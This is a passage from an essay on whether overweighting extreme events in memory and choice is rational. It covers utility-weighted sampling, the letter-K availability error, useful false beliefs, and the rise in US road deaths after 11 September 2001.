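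In most of the door games used to study whether people overweight extreme events in their choices, the risky door and the sure door gave the same number of points on average, so students who cared only about points lost nothing by preferring one of them. Their choices show which outcomes had more influence, but not that this influence made anyone worse off. The clearest sign of a fault is that adding other doors to the game changed how people chose between the same two, because a good rule for choosing shouldn't depend on doors that aren't available in that choice.

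Outside the laboratory, the verdict turns on time. A pedestrian who jumps back from the kerb at the thought of a lorry has a second at most, and if one thought is all she can manage, it had better be about the lorry. She has no better method, so the argument for irrationality fails at its last step. The traveller who cancels a holiday because he can't stop thinking of a plane crash has weeks to decide. He can look up how rarely planes crash, and ten minutes of reading is a small price for a decision he cares about. If he reads the figures, accepts them and stays at home only because the crash keeps coming back to mind, a shortage of time can't excuse him. (If flying makes him miserable, staying at home may be sensible for that reason, since misery has a utility too.)

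### The letter K

Utility-weighted sampling neither predicts nor justifies the error with the letter K. Nothing is at stake with either *kitchen* or *ask*, and when the stakes are equal, utility-weighted sampling reduces to representative sampling. People should then think of words with K in third place twice as often as words that begin with K, but they do the opposite.

The argument for irrationality is easier to make here, at least at first, than with extreme events. A simple count shows that people's answers for the five letters in the study were wrong, and adults who have been reading all their lives can't blame poor information. Cohen might call this a performance error, because it arises from the way memory stores words and not from a faulty principle. But people also inferred how common the words are from how easily they could find them. Anyone who tries to think of words with K in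 third place can notice that the search is awkward for reasons unrelated to how many there are.

People could also have used a better method. Someone could find the first three words in a newspaper that have at least three letters and K in first or third place, then choose the more common position among them. Since two thirds of such words have K in third place, she would be right 74 percent of the time, whereas most people in the original study favoured the wrong position.

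It is still unclear whether the better method was worth the effort. For an unpaid questionnaire it probably wasn't, and a guess was good enough. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any error in a laboratory where nothing is at stake. It also fits badly with the finding that paying people for accuracy didn't help, although the payments were small.

A more interesting defence is that judging by recall works well for most questions about frequency, and that the effort of checking each time whether it suits the question would outweigh the harm from occasional mistakes. Stich describes a toad whose rule for choosing food similarly works well in a pond but badly in a laboratory. After one bad experience with a foul-tasting millipede, the toad never eats another, but it will keep swallowing metal pellets that someone rolls past it until it can hardly move. Stich doubts that the rule's success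 elsewhere makes it appropriate for the pellets, and thinks that many human errors come from applying a rule to problems it doesn't suit.

On the resource-rational view, the rule is rational if it does well across everything a person uses it for, even though it fails for the letter K. On Stich's view, a person who can see that a question is of a new kind ought to notice that her usual method may not suit it, which the toad can't do. The experiment didn't test whether the people in the study could have noticed this without a hint, though asking them how they had arrived at their answer might have helped to show this.

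## Can a strategy be rational if the beliefs it produces are false?

People gained nothing by misjudging the letter K, but Lieder and colleagues think they do benefit from their errors about extreme events. They argue that to choose well after considering only a few possibilities, people should think of extreme events more often than their frequency warrants, "even though this leads to bad inferences" about how common those events are. They think the mind is right to give up some rationality in its beliefs to act more rationally.

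They take the distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Theoretical rationality is about what to believe, practical rationality is about what to do, and the two follow different rules. Someone with two equally good routes home can pick one arbitrarily, but she can't arbitrarily believe that one of them is shorter. Wanting to be home by six is a reason to plan on it, but not to think she will manage it. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman holds that these differences are a reason not to try to reduce one kind of reasoning to the other.

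Practical reasons can still determine how long she spends on a question. If the routes differ by a minute at most, she can sensibly stop measuring them. But the effort of measuring has no bearing on what she should conclude from the measurements she has.

### What is wrong with a useful false belief?

The driver at the parking meter is fined on a tenth of his visits. If his memory favours fines, as it should under the theory, one thought is usually enough for him to make the right choice. But if he also uses that thought to estimate how often wardens catch him, he will answer "always" 69 percent of the time.

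If good decisions justify the process behind them, he should keep the memory that favours fines. He would choose it if he could, and it seems odd to call him irrational for having a memory he would sensibly choose.

That works for the parking decision, but people also use their beliefs for other things. Suppose a company offers to refund his £20 whenever a warden catches him. At the true rate of 10 percent, the cover is worth £2 a visit. If he estimates the rate at 69 percent and multiplies it by £20, he will pay up to £13.80. This counts the £20 twice, once by making fines easy to recall and again in the multiplication. A memory like his works well for someone who decides directly from what comes to mind, but it misleads someone who uses it to estimate a probability and then calculates with that estimate.

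A stricter view is that only evidence can make a belief rational, however useful the belief is. Suppose somebody offers the driver £1,000 to believe that the town has no wardens, and a hypnotist can arrange it. He has an excellent reason to visit the hypnotist, but no evidence for the belief he comes away with. Kelly's *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* asks whether the expected consequences of holding a belief can affect whether it is rational, and what to think of beliefs that people have deliberately brought about in themselves. If the hypnotised driver's belief is irrational even though it earns him money, then on the strict view an estimate of 69 percent is irrational too.

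The comparison isn't exact, because the driver isn't trying to make an estimate. He benefits from what he recalls, and the estimate is a by-product. Whether the estimate is irrational also depends on what counts as his evidence. If he has parked there 100 times and got ten fines, and all 100 visits are part of his evidence, his estimate contradicts it. If his evidence is only the visit that came to mind, a high guess looks much less foolish, though "always" is still too strong a conclusion from one case. Two people could agree on everything that happened in his head and still disagree about which visits count as his evidence.

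The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people with limited minds often have to choose between accurate beliefs and consistent ones, and can reasonably choose accuracy. Someone who thinks beliefs should depend only on evidence might accept that, since the purpose of evidence is to make beliefs accurate. They would find it harder to accept the strategy that Lieder and colleagues describe, which makes beliefs less accurate in order to improve choices.

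They may be conceding more than their theory requires. The driver can choose by acting on what comes to mind, without any view about how common fines are. In the door games, many students thought of the larger win first even though they knew both outcomes were equally common. The false belief appears only when someone wants to estimate a frequency and has nothing better than those thoughts to base it on.

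### Can people discount their own memories?

That suggests a compromise where people may favour extreme events when they choose but should correct for this when they estimate. The model's weights already make this correction when someone recalls several memories, but not when they recall only one.

A driver with only one memory could still do better by considering why it came to mind. Suppose he knows that wardens catch people on 10 percent of visits in lenient towns and 50 percent in strict ones, but has no idea which sort of town this is. Before recalling anything, his best estimate is 30 percent. A fine would be his first thought 69 percent of the time in a lenient town and 95 percent of the time in a strict one. Thinking of a fine is therefore weak evidence, and should raise his estimate only to 33 percent. Thinking of an escape is stronger evidence, and should lower it to 15 percent.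 If he didn't know that his memory favoured fines, thinking of one would raise his estimate to 43 percent.

It is doubtful that people can do anything like this. Fiedler thinks people can't recognise biased samples, and the warning about publicity didn't help the students in Oregon. The reminder in Enke's experiment did help, but those participants knew exactly how the computer had selected what to show them, and people have no such description of how they come to recall some things and not others.

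Other results are more encouraging. People seem to disregard much of what they read in newspapers when they estimate how common different causes of death are. The students in Milan also estimated the share of animals on a list far more accurately than the words they recalled would suggest, though they may have formed an impression of the list without relying on recall. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people might use utility-weighted sampling only on problems where they expect it to work well. They leave this for future research, but if it is true, a plain question about frequency should prompt some other method.

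Discounting is a fair standard for an estimate, then, but it is hard to blame people for not meeting it when they don't know which way their memories are biased. People who do know have less of an excuse, but the warning in Oregon suggests that knowing won't be enough to fix their estimates, so they would do better to look the number up.

### A good rule and a bad answer

Suppose a smoke alarm catches every fire but also goes off for 99 pieces of burnt toast per fire. Each piece of toast takes a minute to check, and each fire caught may save a life, so this alarm is much better than one that ignores toast but misses some fires. Still, when it goes off, the chance of a fire is only 1 percent. Its owner should get up and look every time, but the alarm alone doesn't justify concluding that the house is on fire, and if she finds burnt toast, she has no reason to leave.

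Lieder and colleagues defend a rule in this sense. If their mathematics is right, a person who thinks of extreme outcomes too often will do well over many hurried decisions. That doesn't show that any particular decision was good, still less that she should follow the rule when she has a better way to judge a particular case.

### Driving instead of flying after 11 September 2001

The travellers who avoided planes after the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a hard case for any defence of this kind, because some of them may have died as a result of their caution. Passenger miles flown within the United States fell by 20 percent in October, 17 percent in November and 12 percent in December, compared with a year earlier. Gigerenzer suspected that some of the people who stopped flying had driven instead, and that a number of them had died on the road.

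Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, looked at the last three months of 2001. There were 353 more road deaths than the average for the same months from 1996 to 2000, according to Science News' *9/11’s Fatal Road Toll*. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, extended the count to a year. He subtracted the five-year average from each month's fatal crashes, then subtracted another nine a month because crashes had already been running that far above the average before the attacks. This left 1,505 extra fatal crashes between October 2001 and September 2002. At 1.06 deaths per crash, they killed 1,595 people, about six times as many as the 256 passengers who died on the four planes.

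The timing fits his explanation. On rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long journeys, traffic had been growing by 1 percent a year. It grew by 5.2 percent in the last three months of 2001 and stayed unusually high until the following September, when fatal crashes also returned to normal. Gigerenzer calls his figure an estimate because this kind of study can't rule out every other explanation.

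But extra driving probably doesn't account for all of those deaths. Traffic across all roads grew 0.9 percent a year before the attacks and about 2.9 percent after them, a difference of two percentage points. A typical month had about 3,000 fatal crashes, so if the new miles were as dangerous as the old ones, 2 percent more driving should have added roughly 700 in a year, half the actual surplus.

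Other researchers used different baselines and arrived at larger numbers. A University of Michigan press release, *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004), reports that Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan found 1,018 extra deaths in three months by projecting the trend from the earlier months of 2000 and 2001. That is almost three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, allowed for time trends, weather and road conditions. They attribute 327 deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in all, to travellers' response to the attacks.

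Sivak and Flannagan's findings don't fit a simple switch from planes to highways. Local roads accounted for 45 percent of the increase in deaths. On rural interstates, people drove 4 percent more than expected, but deaths were only 1 percent higher. Pedestrians and cyclists also made up a disproportionate share of the additional deaths, and few of them could have been making long trips in place of flights.

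Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, review the argument that followed. Su and colleagues noted in 2009 that American traffic had grown by an average of 2.91 percent a year since 1970, which makes growth of 2.9 percent look ordinary. They found a significant rise in deaths only in the Northeast, where more drivers were also cited for alcohol and drugs, and concluded that stress had made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. In the last months of 2001, monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Deaths rose in the states where driving had risen, and not particularly near New York.

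*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a comment on the 2004 article, raises a more basic objection. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals did from totals for a whole population. Fewer people flew and more people died in cars, but the totals don't show that anyone who died had given up a flight. As Ayton and colleagues note, some people may also have avoided airports because of the new security checks rather than out of fear. There is strong evidence that road deaths rose, and decent but indirect evidence that fear of flying caused much of the rise.

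What fearful people do also depends on the alternatives they have. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* reports that they didn't travel by road instead and that road deaths didn't rise. Ayton and colleagues found that after the London bombings in July 2005, people made 7.1 percent fewer underground journeys than expected and cycled 10.6 percent more. In the second half of the year there were 214 more cyclist casualties than expected, a rise of 15 percent, and no rise in casualties from car accidents. Avoiding trains therefore appears to have caused harm in London but not in Madrid.

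### Does the theory excuse the drivers?

Gigerenzer cites a calculation that driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill a person as taking a nonstop flight. Flying would therefore have had to become 25 times as dangerous before driving 300 miles was equally safe.

Ayton and colleagues point out that switching from flying to driving after September 11, 2001 looks foolish partly because of hindsight, since at the time the attacks might have been the start of a series. Somebody did try to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks later, and in London in 2005, four attempted bombings failed two weeks after the successful ones. They compare the problem to an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. If a good formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, a sensible person ignores the formula on learning that he has just broken his leg. Meehl thought that such cases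 were very rare and that people should almost always trust the formula.

After four planes were hijacked in one morning, people could reasonably have thought for a while that the past safety record of flying no longer applied. That justification weakened with each month that passed without another such attack, but people kept driving more for a year.

Utility-weighted sampling justifies the drivers' choice less than it first seems to. Under the theory, a person comparing two options is more likely to think of possibilities that make a big difference between them. Dying in a car is about as bad as dying in a plane, so for a traveller choosing between the two, only the probabilities matter. On a 300-mile trip, a fatal car crash should come to mind 25 times as often as a fatal plane crash, and if a single thought of a fatal crash decided her choice, she would fly 96 percent of the time. She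 would be indifferent only if she considered death in a hijacking 25 times as bad as death on the road.

The theory can better account for a traveller who stays at home, because then no other outcome is as terrible as a plane crash. It can't explain why someone would think of a plane crash and not a car crash. The likelier cause is television, which showed the attacks over and over but not the 3,000 or so fatal road crashes that happened every month. Memories of that footage would favour the plane crash even if people sampled exactly as Lieder and colleagues recommend.

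### Knowing the odds and ignoring them

Legal scholars and economists have mostly worried about how this kind of fear affects public policy. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, argue that frightening risks come to mind so easily that people overestimate how frequent they are and then do too much to prevent them. They also describe *probability neglect*, in which fear stops people from paying attention to the odds at all.

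A draft of the article, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), describes an experiment in which 67 Harvard law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in 100,000 or one in a million. With a plain description, the average was $241 for the larger risk and $59 for the smaller. When the question described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $250 and $212, so a tenfold difference in risk hardly changed what students would pay. An earlier study by Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of a painful electric shock, the median person would pay $7 and $10.

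The evidence is weaker than the confident claims made about it suggest. The groups in the arsenic experiment had between 13 and 20 people each, and nobody paid for cleaner water. Ayton and colleagues also cite *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project, as finding the opposite of Rottenstreich and Hsee's result.

If probability neglect is real, it leads people with accurate beliefs to make poor decisions, which is the reverse of the trade that Lieder and colleagues describe. The law students knew the risk because the question stated it, but they ignored it when deciding how much they would pay. Utility-weighted sampling doesn't justify this, since probability is one of the two factors in its formula. Probability neglect would also mean that giving people the right figure won't always change what they do.

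### Who should correct the error?

We can excuse a person for an error and still try to correct it. In the first days after the attacks, a woman who drove 300 miles to a funeral had little time and alarming news, and she could not know what would happen next. It would be harsh to call her irrational, but it would still have been a good idea to tell her about the 12 miles, because a mistake can do just as much harm when nobody is to blame for it.

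People can also correct a false estimate without changing what comes to mind. The pedestrian at the kerb would be worse off if people trained themselves to recall dangers only as often as they happen, but a published figure can correct the estimate and leave the memory as it is. Gigerenzer recommends telling the public plainly how the risks of flying and driving compare. He doesn't expect the facts to change everyone's behaviour, but thinks they would help people understand and control their first reactions.

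Numbers don't always calm people's fears. When residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built near a chemical dump, received studies showing little evidence of harm, some seemed to become more frightened. Zeckhauser and Sunstein therefore put more faith in institutions. They want regulators to weigh costs against benefits using the best available probabilities, and a central office to check that rules address serious problems. Sunstein was about to run that office for the Obama administration. They accept that reassurance has value, as when the sound of police horses at night calms a street even though the patrols catch few criminals, but they don't think public fear should determine policy.

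The case for correction is strongest with institutions, because the defence that time is scarce hardly applies to them. An agency that takes a year to write a rule can count deaths instead of recalling them. It is also likely to multiply a probability by the harm, as the driver did with the refund offer. If the probability came from somebody's vivid memories, the harm has already inflated it, so the calculation counts the harm twice.

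Institutions don't always use their advantage. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein write that the accident nevertheless ended construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years, and that the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more damage to people's health. Stewart and Mueller, whose work Ayton and colleagues cite, estimated that the extra American spending on homeland security after 2001 cost between $64 million and $600 million a year for each life it saved. Regulators normally consider $1 million to $10 million reasonable.
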